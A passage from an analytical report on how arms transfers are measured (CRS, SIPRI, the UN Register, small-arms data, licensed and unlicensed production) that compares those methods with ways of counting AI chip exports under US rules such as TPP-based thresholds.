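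CRS figures are still useful for some purposes. They cover ammunition, spare parts, training and military construction, most of which SIPRI's database leaves out. They also seem to draw on American intelligence, which may include deals that never become public. Wezeman objects that nobody can verify secret sources and that a US government publication may be biased. Both objections are fair, but there isn't always a better option. China and Belarus publish nothing on the value of their arms exports, so Perlo Freeman had to use CRS, WMEAT or the commercial publisher IHS Jane's for those two countries. WMEAT's upward correction of the official figures for direct commercial sales was also justified, because those figures are too low, but it was much too large.

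### Licences, orders and deliveries

Governments publish the value of the licences they grant, the orders their companies sign or the arms their companies deliver. Some publish two of these, and very few publish all three. Britain, Israel and South Korea publish orders but not deliveries.

A licence only gives permission, and the company may never use it. French companies used to need one licence to negotiate a sale, another to sign the contract and a third to deliver the goods. In 2015 France merged these into a single licence, which it grants before negotiations. Most negotiations fail, so most licences are now for sales that never happen. According to Perlo Freeman, the value of the licences rose to about €150 billion a year, while French deliveries averaged $5.8 billion a year in 2012–16.

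Even the French licence figure varies by source. Bromley and Trittenbach list French licences of only about $19 billion for 2015 and $15 billion for 2016. Their table labels these amounts as licences, but they look more like the value of signed orders than of permissions to negotiate.

Dividing by a standard number would not reliably correct for unused licences, because the ratio of licences to deliveries differs between countries and changes over time. Perlo Freeman compared the two over the long term and found a ratio of about 1:1 in Sweden and 10:1 in Hungary, with no apparent reason for the difference. In Bromley and Trittenbach's data, Swedish licences were worth less than Swedish deliveries in every year from 2007 to 2015, then more than five times as much in 2016. Hungary's licences for the whole decade were worth about 14 times its deliveries.

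Open licences cause the opposite error, making the published total too low. An ordinary licence covers a fixed quantity of goods with a stated value, but an open licence lets a company ship a type of equipment repeatedly, in any quantity, until it expires, so there is no value to publish. In the second quarter of 2017, Britain issued 33 ordinary licences for exports to Saudi Arabia, worth £836 million. It also issued or amended 11 open licences for the country, covering 216 categories of equipment, which added nothing to the published total. Britain uses open licences more than most European countries. In 2007 its licences were worth $2.1 billion, while its export orders were worth $22.4 billion.

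Orders are closer to what finally arrives. Perlo Freeman calculated that about 90 per cent of American foreign military sales, by value, and about 78 per cent of French orders were eventually delivered. But the delays can be long. Of the weapons that foreign customers ordered from Britain in 1999–2007, measured in TIV, 46 per cent arrived within five years and almost 9 per cent took more than ten. These delays are one reason why CRS put new orders worldwide at $79.9 billion in 2015 but deliveries at only $46.2 billion.

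Orders may also be for something other than weapons. British export orders peaked at £9.8 billion in 2013, mainly because of a contract to service Saudi Arabia's Typhoon aircraft. The volume of major arms ordered that year was low.

Licences, orders and deliveries are each useful for a different purpose. Licences show what a government is willing to sell and to whom, which a parliament needs to know to check whether the government is following its own export law. Orders show how well a country's arms companies are doing and give some warning of what will arrive later. Only deliveries show what the recipient has received. Treating licences for AI chips as a measure of a country's computing power would repeat WMEAT's mistake.

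### Measuring German exports in 2011

Holtom and colleagues compared SIPRI's figures with those of CRS and the German government for a single country and year:

| Source | What it counts | German exports in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Major arms delivered | 1.2 billion TIV |
| CRS | Deliveries of weapons, ammunition, spare parts and services | $1.6 billion |
| German government | Deliveries of "war weapons" | €1.3 billion ($1.65 billion) |
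| German government | Individual licences for all military equipment | €5.4 billion ($6.9 billion) |
| CRS | New agreements | $100 million |

The three figures for deliveries are close "purely by coincidence", according to Holtom and colleagues. One is in TIVs, which are not dollars, and the two in money cover different goods. German companies have to report deliveries of war weapons, a legal category, but not of other military equipment. War weapons made up only about 31 per cent of the value of the individual licences. CRS tries to count nearly everything military, including services.

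The CRS figure should therefore be well above the German one. If war weapons made up the same share of deliveries as of licences, which is only a guess, total German deliveries would have been about $5.3 billion, more than three times the CRS figure. Holtom and colleagues conclude that CRS probably underestimated German exports. They found a similar problem in the CRS figures for orders. CRS put Germany's 2006 agreements with developing countries at $1.9 billion and attributed them to submarine deals with Brazil and Israel. Public sources valued those two deals alone at about $2.6 billion.

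The choice of measure also affects the trend. Between 2010 and 2011, German deliveries of war weapons fell from €2.1 billion to €1.3 billion and SIPRI's figure for Germany halved, but the value of individual export licences rose from €4.7 billion to €5.4 billion. A politician could have used official German figures to claim either that arms exports were rising or that they were falling.

For some purposes the differences don't matter much. SIPRI ranked Germany fifth among the world's exporters of major arms in 2011 and CRS ranked it sixth, so either source is enough to tell whether Germany was a large exporter.

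### Adding national figures into a world total

SIPRI also estimates the value of the world arms trade in dollars, separately from its TIV figures. It adds up national figures and uses the best kind available for each country. SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade* gives the order of preference for 2022:

1. deliveries in 2022;
2. deliveries in 2021;
3. orders in 2021, at full value;
4. licences in 2022, at half their value.

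SIPRI makes exceptions for two countries. It doubles the value of Canada's deliveries because the Canadian figures exclude exports to the United States, which make up more than half of the total. It uses half the value of Germany's export licences because the German delivery figures cover only war weapons.

The total for 2022 was at least $138 billion. SIPRI expects the true figure to be higher, partly because China publishes no figures that could be included.

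Halving the value of the licences is the weakest step. SIPRI bases it on countries that publish both licences and deliveries, but it would be badly wrong for a country like Hungary if it stopped publishing deliveries. The result also depends on which licences are counted. In 2011 Germany granted €5.4 billion in individual licences and another €5.38 billion in collective licences for joint military projects. Halving the total gives €5.4 billion, compared with €2.7 billion for the individual licences alone. Bromley and Trittenbach's table includes licences for joint projects.

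SIPRI's great advantage is that it cites a public source for each recent national figure, so critics can change an assumption and recalculate the total. They cannot do this with CRS's figures, and would find it difficult with those from IHS Jane's, which charges for its data and does not disclose its method. Jane's put world deliveries in 2016 at $62.3 billion. Bromley and Trittenbach, using nearly the same rules SIPRI uses today, estimated at least $88.4 billion for that year.

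### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The United Nations set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after the Gulf War. It was meant to build trust between states and give early warning of dangerous build-ups, rather than to produce statistics. According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, states should report their imports and exports for the previous year by 31 May. Reporting is voluntary. The Register has seven categories of major arms:

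- battle tanks;
- armoured combat vehicles;
- large-calibre artillery;
- combat aircraft, including drones;
- attack helicopters, including drones;
- warships;
- missiles and missile launchers.

UNODA now also asks states to report small arms and light weapons. States report numbers of weapons, so the Register avoids the problems with prices and licences, but it gives no way to compare a warship with a missile.

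States may also report the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own industry, which would help fill the largest gap in SIPRI's database. Wezeman and colleagues found that only 20 of the 43 reports for 2018 included either kind of information. A UN group of government experts that reviewed the Register in 2019 considered giving domestic purchases the same status as imports and exports, but its members could not agree.

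Participation has fallen a long way since its peak in 2001, when 126 states reported, including those that had no transfers to declare. By February 2017 only 44 had reported for 2015, and China, France and Italy were among those that had not. The number has since partly recovered. UNODA received 74 reports in 2023 and 65 in 2024, and by late August 2026 about 70 states had reported for 2025. Small year-to-year changes mean little, since some reports arrive late and technical problems have kept others out of the online database.

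A few countries export most of the world's weapons, so the Register can cover most of the trade even if many countries do not report. UNODA estimates that it captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. All of the ten largest exporters except France reported for 2018. If the largest exporters all reported accurately, researchers could work out most of what other countries import without reports from the importers.

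But 90 per cent looks like an upper limit, because reports are often incomplete. Wezeman and colleagues found transfers in public sources, sometimes in governments' own publications, that were missing from those governments' reports to the UN. A government can also meet the minimum request by giving only a number for each category. "Twelve combat aircraft" could mean new fighters or forty-year-old ones, and states generally don't specify whether weapons are second-hand. The categories omit transport and refuelling aircraft, air defence systems and radars on land or in aircraft. Eight groups of experts had examined the Register by 2020, but the UN had made only very minor changes.

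Despite its faults, the Register contains governments' own formal statements of what they bought or sold, which SIPRI cannot produce. A neighbouring country can ask a government about its statement, or ask why it didn't submit one. For a diplomat worried about an arms build-up, this may be more useful than a better estimate from SIPRI.

### Comparing the two sides' reports

The exporter and the importer can each report an international transfer. If one country reports exporting 20 tanks and the importer reports nothing, the tanks still appear in the Register. If the importer reports 12, at least one government has made a mistake, or the two have counted at different times or put the vehicles in different categories. Wezeman and colleagues found that inconsistencies usually point to an omission, although states occasionally report too many weapons.

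The comparison can also give an idea of how much trade neither side has reported. Imagine 100 transfers, of which exporters report 80 and importers report 50. If the two sides' decisions to report are unrelated, the transfers will divide like this:

| | Importer reports | Importer does not report |
|---|---|---|
| **Exporter reports** | 40 | 40 |
| **Exporter does not report** | 10 | 10 |

A researcher can see only 90 of these transfers, but can estimate the rest:

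*reported by neither = reported by exporter only × reported by importer only ÷ reported by both*

Here that gives 40 × 10 ÷ 40 = 10, which is correct. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Unfortunately, the assumption is unrealistic for weapons. Two governments that want to keep a sale secret will both leave it out, and secretive governments may well prefer to trade with each other. The sum will then give too low an answer. (Records of AI chip sales allow a similar comparison, between billing and shipping addresses.)

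### Small arms and the trades that nobody reports

The problem is worst for small arms, which are cheap, easy to hide and absent from SIPRI's database. For twenty years the Norwegian Initiative on Small Arms Transfers (NISAT) was the main source on who sold them to whom, compiling governments' reports of their exports and imports.

Lebacher, Thurner and Kauermann (2019), in *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading*, used NISAT's data to look for trades that might be missing from it. They studied the 59 countries most active in the trade in military small arms and ammunition from 1992 to 2014, which accounted for between 73 and 91 per cent of the value recorded each year. There are 3,422 possible links from an exporter to an importer among these countries, and in every year more than 2,000 of them had no recorded trade, either because no trade took place or because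 it went unrecorded.

Their model starts from the gravity equation, a standard tool in economics that predicts more trade between larger economies and, usually, less trade over longer distances. It adds the effects of related trades, such as the exporter's other sales, the importer's other purchases and sales in the opposite direction:

*underlying tendency to trade = effects of related trades + effects of the two countries' characteristics + chance*

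A trade appears in the data only if this tendency exceeds a threshold. When no trade is recorded, the model treats the tendency as unknown but below the threshold. The computer fills in likely values for these unknown tendencies, uses them to re-estimate the effects, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The effects of related trades were strong and stable over time. Past trade was a good guide to present trade, and countries' exports of civilian guns were closely connected with their exports of military ones. An empty entry therefore looks odd if, for example, the exporter sells the same country many sporting guns and used to sell it military rifles. Lebacher and colleagues used the model to identify countries with a stronger tendency to export or import than their recorded trade reflects. They also tested the method on simulated data.

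They call the result *potential* under-reporting, which seems right because the model cannot distinguish a secret sale from one that a government blocked for political reasons. The model also learns what normal trade looks like from the reports, so if a whole group of countries has always hidden its trade, it may treat the missing reports as normal. It is probably most useful for deciding where to look first. Investigators still have to find evidence of a sale, such as a shipping record or a rifle with a serial number.

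Nobody can repeat the exercise with newer NISAT data, because the project's funding ended in the autumn of 2017. Among the database's many weaknesses, Wezeman mentioned a delay of two years or more, a bias towards countries that publish figures, and little information about armed groups. He still suggested that governments consider reviving it. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, had used the data for a regular chapter in its yearbook, which ended in 2016. Wezeman took the two closures as evidence that steady funding for this kind of work is hard to find.

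The Small Arms Survey now uses UN Comtrade, the largest collection of international customs statistics. According to its *Data sources and caveats*, 156 countries reported more than 77,500 transfers of small arms for 2019–24. The figures draw on both imports and exports, so a transfer is missing only if neither country reports it. They therefore cover trade involving at least one open government much better than trade between two secretive ones.

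Customs data work better for small arms than for most other weapons. The customs codes have a category for arms and ammunition and another for tanks and other armoured vehicles, but they group military aircraft and warships with civilian aircraft and ships. In 2016 the United States exported $5.4 billion of arms and ammunition and $1.7 billion of armoured vehicles and their parts. Together these were a small part of its arms exports. Comtrade is a reasonable substitute for NISAT but not for SIPRI's database.

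## Weapons built under licence and unlicensed copies

A country can acquire a weapon without anyone shipping it across a border. A foreign company may sell the right to build it, usually with drawings, machine tools or training, and the buyer's factory then makes it. Other factories build copies without permission. This part of the arms trade most resembles the copying of AI models, because the supplier still has the design after passing it on.

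### SIPRI's rule for licensed production

SIPRI counts a weapon built under licence as a transfer from the country that granted the licence. It dates the transfer to when the recipient's forces receive the finished weapon. In 2025, for example, Australia received two K-9 self-propelled guns that it had built under licence from a South Korean company. SIPRI valued this transfer at 9 million TIV, the same as if South Korea had shipped the guns.

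Before 2006, SIPRI tried to estimate the licensor's share of the work and adjusted the value accordingly. It stopped because the margins of error were large. The change made the figures more consistent, but a licensor that supplies only drawings now gets as much credit as one that ships nearly complete kits.

SIPRI counts the weapons produced under a licence but gives the licence itself no value in TIV, so its figures don't measure the spread of know-how. A country that builds tanks under licence for twenty years appears to import tanks throughout that period, while a country that buys an entire production line but never builds anything appears to have received nothing.

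The rule has one exception. SIPRI leaves weapons out, or removes them if it has already counted them, when it is confident that the builder had no valid licence, broke the licence's terms or kept building after the licensor withdrew it.

### Fifteen aircraft that never left Russia

In June 2014 Ukraine banned military exports to Russia, which had annexed Crimea. Yet *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2020* (Wezeman, Kuimova and Wezeman, 2021) lists Russia as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20. Russia received 20 per cent of Ukraine's arms exports, behind China with 36 per cent and ahead of Thailand with 17 per cent.

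SIPRI knew of no major arms that had physically gone from Ukraine to Russia after 2014. The figure came from 15 An-148 transport aircraft that the Russian company VASO had built in Russia. In 2005, the Ukrainian company Antonov, which owns the design, had licensed VASO to build it. VASO received the order for the 15 aircraft in 2013, a year before the ban, and delivered the last to the Russian military in 2018.

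Both sides accepted that Russia had built the aircraft. They disagreed about whether the licence was still valid at the time. SIPRI had three reasons to think that it might have been:

- A Ukrainian media report in 2019 quoted UkrOboronProm, the state-owned group that included Antonov, as saying that production had continued under the licence.
- In 2016 VASO's parent company announced that it would build no more An-148s after this order, which suggested that it did not plan to carry on without Ukrainian parts.
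- It was unclear whether the ban covered existing agreements, or whether it applied at all to an aircraft that Antonov had designed for civilian passengers.

In the Kyiv Post's *Despite Swedish institute’s claim, Ukraine says it stopped selling weapons to Russia*, Antonov said that the "execution of the license agreement" had ended in 2015 and that it had supplied VASO with no components after 2014. The agreement had reportedly required Ukraine to supply about 30 per cent of the components. SIPRI accepted that VASO might have used parts delivered before the ban, or replaced Ukrainian parts with Russian ones, which would have broken the agreement.

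Mustafa Nayyem, UkrOboronProm's deputy director-general, called it absurd to suppose that two warring nations would supply each other with weapons. This misses the point, since SIPRI's rule does not require Ukraine to have supplied anything after 2014. He also complained, with more justification, that SIPRI had never asked UkrOboronProm for data. SIPRI was relying on a single press report of the group's position.

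That report may also be weaker evidence than it sounds. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN carried a statement in which UkrOboronProm denied SIPRI's figures for 2014–18. UkrOboronProm explained that Russia had built the An-148s under Antonov's licence, so SIPRI viewed them as imports from Ukraine. If this is the statement SIPRI had in mind, UkrOboronProm was describing SIPRI's reasoning, not clearly confirming that the licence was still in force. UkrOboronProm also objected to SIPRI's dates, because SIPRI counted engines only when Russian forces received the finished ship or aircraft, so Ukrainian engines that arrived before the ban could appear as later transfers.

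SIPRI judged the evidence that the licence was invalid "at best weak and contradictory". It kept the aircraft in its data and noted the uncertainty. It argued that including only clear-cut cases would leave its data significantly incomplete, and that where a weapon is made matters little to anyone tracking military capabilities. It promised to remove the aircraft if it found compelling evidence that Ukraine had ended the agreement or Russia had broken it.

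Antonov's statement looks like evidence of this kind, but Antonov had an obvious reason to make it. Stopping work under an agreement also may not be the same as cancelling it. The statement evidently did not persuade SIPRI, because a year later *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2021* (Wezeman, Kuimova and Wezeman, 2022) still listed Russia as the third-largest recipient, with 13 per cent of Ukraine's exports for 2017–21. Russia is no longer among the top three recipients in George and colleagues' figures for 2021–25, but only because 2018 now falls outside the five-year period.

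If the aircraft made up all of Russia's 20 per cent, removing them from the database would have cut Ukraine's share of world exports in 2016–20 from 0.9 to about 0.7 per cent and raised China's share of Ukrainian exports from 36 to 45 per cent. The Russian military would have had the same 15 aircraft either way, so for measuring the spread of a capability, it would be better to label such weapons as unlicensed than to delete them.

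### Who owns the designs and who copies them

Researchers who want to count unlicensed copies need other sources. The fullest attempt for small arms and light weapons is the Small Arms Survey's *Multiplying the Sources*, published in 2007. It found 52 countries making weapons to foreign designs, which came from 17 countries. Twelve of those 17 were also making weapons to foreign designs.

The study identified 212 cases, where a case is one country's production of one foreign design. It classified a case as licensed or unlicensed only if a source explicitly described it that way, and classified the rest as unclear.

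| | Licensed | Unlicensed | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 121 (57%) | 51 (24%) | 40 (19%) | 212 |
| Designs owned by Russia | 22 | 33 | 27 | 82 |
| Foreign designs made in China | 1 | 17 | 6 | 24 |

The unlicensed share could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 43 per cent, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. These are shares of cases, not of weapons, although the study's list of main findings mixes up the two. A workshop that makes a few hundred pistols counts as much as a factory that makes 50,000 rifles.

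Russia's position stems from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union gave its allies production licences, mostly free of charge, on condition that they asked permission before exporting the weapons. The Russian government claims that most of these licences have since expired, but many of the factories kept producing weapons. Only 18 of the 130 cases that did not involve Russian designs were clearly unlicensed.

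How hard a weapon is to make also affects how often people copy it. Portable anti-aircraft missiles are very complex, and the study found no clearly unlicensed production of them outside the Soviet designs. Pistols are much easier to make, and 47 per cent of the non-Soviet side-arm cases were unlicensed or unclear.

To estimate how many weapons these producers made, the Small Arms Survey took the known output of ten countries that built small arms under licence. It assumed that a production run lasts 15 to 20 years, which gave an average of 9,600 to 10,500 weapons a year for each licence. It then multiplied this by the 55 cases that involved military rifles, assault rifles and carbines:

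*55 × 9,600 to 10,500 = about 530,000 to 580,000 weapons a year*

Earlier editions of the Survey put annual world production of military small arms at 700,000 to 900,000, so producers using other people's designs made roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the total.

The Small Arms Survey calls this a rough estimate. The weakest assumption is probably that unlicensed factories make as many weapons as licensed ones. Of the 55 cases, 20 were unlicensed or unclear. If those factories made only half as many weapons as the licensed ones, the total would be about 450,000, or 50 to 64 per cent of world production. That would still be a large share for a trade that barely appears in transfer statistics.

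### Why nobody can take know-how back

A licence can limit how many weapons the buyer makes, for how long and for whom. An agreement with Russia, for instance, allowed Venezuela to assemble at most 25,000 Kalashnikov rifles a year for ten years. But once a factory has the drawings, machines and trained workers, it can ignore the limits. Bulgaria went on making Kalashnikovs after its licence expired around 1999. The Small Arms Survey concludes that withdrawing a licence would usually make little difference.

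Know-how can also spread beyond the first country that copies a weapon. Iran makes an unlicensed copy of a Chinese rifle that is itself an unlicensed copy of the American M16. China copied a Soviet Kalashnikov without a licence, then sold Bangladesh a licence to make the Chinese version. A count that labels Bangladesh's rifles as licensed correctly records the deal with China but omits the earlier copying.

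Small changes can make it hard to say whether something is a copy at all. Mexico planned to build the German G36 rifle under licence, then announced its own rifle, the FX05, which looks almost exactly the same. The Mexican defence ministry presented it as a separate design. Heckler & Koch, which makes the G36, confirmed that it had granted no licence and was investigating whether Mexico had copied parts of the firing mechanism. (Distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on another's outputs, raises a similar problem.)

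A recipient of a weapon design cannot always build it. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, describe how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to explode their own, because they had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans had learned from experience. In the 1970s a Chinese company arranged to assemble the Rolls-Royce Spey jet engine, hoping to learn to make its own version. It largely failed, even though Rolls-Royce offered training. The production run was small, and the Chinese engineers were reluctant to tell their British partners what they were doing.

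A file of model weights is closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint, because the recipient does not have to learn how to train a model.

### Designer, maker and user

A statistician can credit a weapon to the country that designed it, the country that made it or the country that uses it. The three can all be different:

| Weapons | Designer | Maker | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 An-148 transport aircraft | Ukraine | Russia | Russia |
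| 2 K-9 guns delivered in 2025 | South Korea | Australia | Australia |
| 40,000 Kalashnikovs for the new Iraqi army | Soviet Union | Bulgaria | Iraq |

The American administration in Iraq put the Iraqi order out to tender in 2003, and Bulgaria won it at about $65 a rifle. Russia considered such exports a violation of the old Soviet agreements, so a map that credits the designer would show Russia arming Iraq through a sale it opposed. A map of makers would show Bulgaria as the supplier, and a map of users would show only that Iraq had 40,000 more rifles.

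The ranking of countries in the Small Arms Survey's 212 cases also depends on whether we count the country that designed the weapon or the one that made it. Russia leads the designers with 82 cases, followed by Germany with 34 and Belgium with 27. China leads the makers with 24, followed by Bulgaria with 17 and Egypt with 11. The study has no equivalent list of users, because many of these weapons go abroad and the makers do not reliably declare where.

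Data on who designs weapons help trace how know-how spreads, and data on who makes them help identify who could stop a supply. Judging who has become more dangerous requires data on who uses them. SIPRI's rule for licensed weapons records the designer and the user but leaves out the maker. Anyone counting derivative AI models will also have to choose which of the three to record.

### Blueprints and software sent electronically

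Export controls apply to designs as well as weapons. The main international control lists cover blueprints and other technical data, certain software, and knowledge that people pass on through training or advice. A company may need a licence to email a controlled blueprint abroad, just as it would to post a paper copy.

In 2018, Bromley and Maletta found that the European Union's rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covered faxes, emails and phone calls to places outside the EU. A company needed a licence even to send controlled data to its own foreign branch or upload the data to a server abroad. Dutch guidance applied the rule to phone calls only if they described the technology in enough detail for the listener to reproduce it. The United States went further in one respect, treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country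 as an export.

These rules are hard to enforce because an email, unlike a crate, does not pass through customs and leaves no clear physical trace. Officials therefore depend heavily on companies and universities to police themselves, which can mean recording every email, upload and download that contains controlled material. These records would be the obvious starting point for counting electronic transfers, but they are scattered among the exporters, and anyone who deliberately broke the rules would have good reason not to keep them.

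Cloud storage makes it unclear what counts as an export. A provider may move a customer's file between servers in several countries, depending on where there is spare capacity. European governments disagreed about whether the export takes place when someone uploads the file or when someone downloads it, and whether to go by the location of the server or of the person who opens the file. It was also unclear whether the customer or the provider should apply for the licence. Two governments with identical records could therefore report different numbers of exports.

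## AI chip exports measured by performance

Lawful sales of AI chips are the part of the AI trade that most resembles arms deliveries. A chip is a physical object with a known maker, it can be in only one place, and it passes through customs when it goes abroad. SIPRI would leave AI chips out of its database because they are components with mostly civilian uses, but many of its methods would also work for them. Anyone counting chips also has one advantage over SIPRI, because the US government has published a formula for calculating a chip's performance.

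### How the US rule scores a chip

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which sets out the mainly civilian goods whose export the United States restricts:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation*

Training or running a model consists mostly of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same result for both. If the results still differ, the highest one counts.

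The rule uses a chip's theoretical peak speed, without shortcuts that skip over zeros. This is easy to get wrong when reading a data sheet. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, advertises its H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers. Without the shortcut the speed is 989 trillion, which already includes the factor of 2:

*H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP*

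The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,824. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

We convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its TPP by that of an H100. An H20 is 2,368 ÷ 15,824, or about 0.15 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a table of estimated sales, uses the same ratio, converting 139,117 H20s sold in early 2024 into 20,807 H100-equivalents. The table lists an H200 as 1 H100-equivalent and an older A100 as 0.32, which also match their TPP ratios.

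Anyone with a chip's data sheet can check its TPP, so Perlo Freeman's complaint about SIPRI's undisclosed values does not apply here. It is less clear that TPP measures the right thing.

### What the H20 does to a ranking

Lee and colleagues suggested testing the TIV by expressing every weapon as a number of helicopters, in two different units. We can do the same for AI chips by expressing each one as a number of H100s, first by TPP and then by memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its memory.

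| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Value in H100s, by TPP | Value in H100s, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |

Bandwidth matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights that take up 70 gigabytes, and it is writing for a single user. An H100 can read those weights at most 48 times per second, which limits it to 48 tokens per second. An H20's limit is 57. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* confirms that memory usually limits token generation.

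The H20 is much slower than the H100 at reading a long document, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights, which makes processing speed the main limit. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 14,000 trillion operations to read a document of 100,000 tokens. At peak 8-bit speed, that takes about 7 seconds on an H100 and 47 seconds on an H20. Training is also mostly limited by processing speed. Serving many users at once falls somewhere in between, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each user. An H20 is therefore worth between about a seventh of an H100 and slightly more than one, depending on the job.

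The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one country receives 50,000 H100s and another receives 200,000 H20s. The first country leads by TPP, with 50,000 H100-equivalents to the second's 30,000, but the second has almost five times as much total memory bandwidth.

Real sales show the same problem. Epoch AI's central estimates for 2024 add up to about 963,000 H20s and 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The H20s' total TPP was 5 per cent of that of the other two combined. Their total bandwidth was between 30 and 43 per cent, depending on how many of the others were H200s. Since Nvidia made the H20 for China, a ranking by TPP will place China about right for its ability to train models but too low for its ability to run them.

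TPP also excludes the speed of connections between chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model together. Under the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections, but Epoch AI counts an H800 as a full H100. TPP excludes software too. SemiAnalysis points out that a chip with a very high peak speed can perform worse than a slower one whose software keeps it busier. Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's, so counting Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100 probably overstates its performance.

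These flaws resemble the TIV's, but no company designs a tank to get a low TIV, whereas Nvidia had a good reason to design a chip with a low TPP. One of the thresholds in the American rules is a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's is 2,368.

### Rationing chips by country

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration AI chips by TPP. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, divided other countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Each of the remaining countries, which were the majority, got a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–27:

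*790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 49,900 H100s*

The cap had several exceptions. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. A company that passed a security review could get a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could get general approval if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside the group of allies.

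Rationing by performance makes more sense than rationing by the number of chips. A country could have used its allowance to buy about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 TPP each. A cap of 50,000 chips of any kind would have encouraged buyers to choose B200s.

But the rule, like the unit, didn't account for memory bandwidth. The H20's TPP was too low for the cap to apply, so a country could have bought any number of H20s without using its allowance. 50,000 H20s would have had more total memory bandwidth than the 50,000 H100s that the cap allowed.

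The caps never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an agreement from the same month that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That annual number is about ten times what the cap would have allowed over three years, and the difference would be larger with newer chips.

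### The rules in late 2026

The United States now controls chip exports mainly through licences for particular countries, buyers and chips. Its policy on sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the bandwidth of the H20's memory or of its connections to other chips. A few months later the government agreed to grant such licences.

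In January 2026 the American government went further and began to consider licences for more powerful chips case by case, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, while the B200 exceeds them. The bandwidth limit suggests that American officials had come to see TPP alone as a poor guide. Exporters also have to show that their sales to China will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

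Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, reports that in July ZTE joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the large Chinese companies allowed to buy the H200. Chips of the B200's generation, called Blackwell, remained off limits.

Chinese companies with permission to buy chips may not receive them, because the Chinese government can also restrict imports. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. A count of exports to China would include the 600,000 chips, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but a count of chips in use in mainland data centres would not. The two counts would differ by about twelve times the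 old cap for a middle-group country.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these changes, among others:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transaction.
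- The rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that the United States considers security risks, one of which consists of countries under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, presented this as a way to align the rules for remote access with those for shipments.

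These licences and reports could give American officials a good picture of where chips are going. Outsiders will see much less, because American law generally keeps individual export licences confidential. There is nothing like the UN Register for chips, so researchers have to estimate the trade from other sources.

### Estimating sales from company accounts

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the media. Where a company publishes enough about its revenue, the basic method is to estimate how much it earned from each type of chip and divide by the price to get the number sold. Neither the revenue nor the price is known exactly, so Epoch AI gives a central estimate and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should have about a 90 per cent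 chance of containing the true number if the assumptions are right.

The uncertainty varies a great deal between companies. These are some of the estimates for the third quarter of 2024:

| Chip | Number sold, central estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 | 791,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 274,000 | 212,000–354,000 | 41,000 |
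| Amazon Trainium2 | 125,000 | none given | 84,000 |
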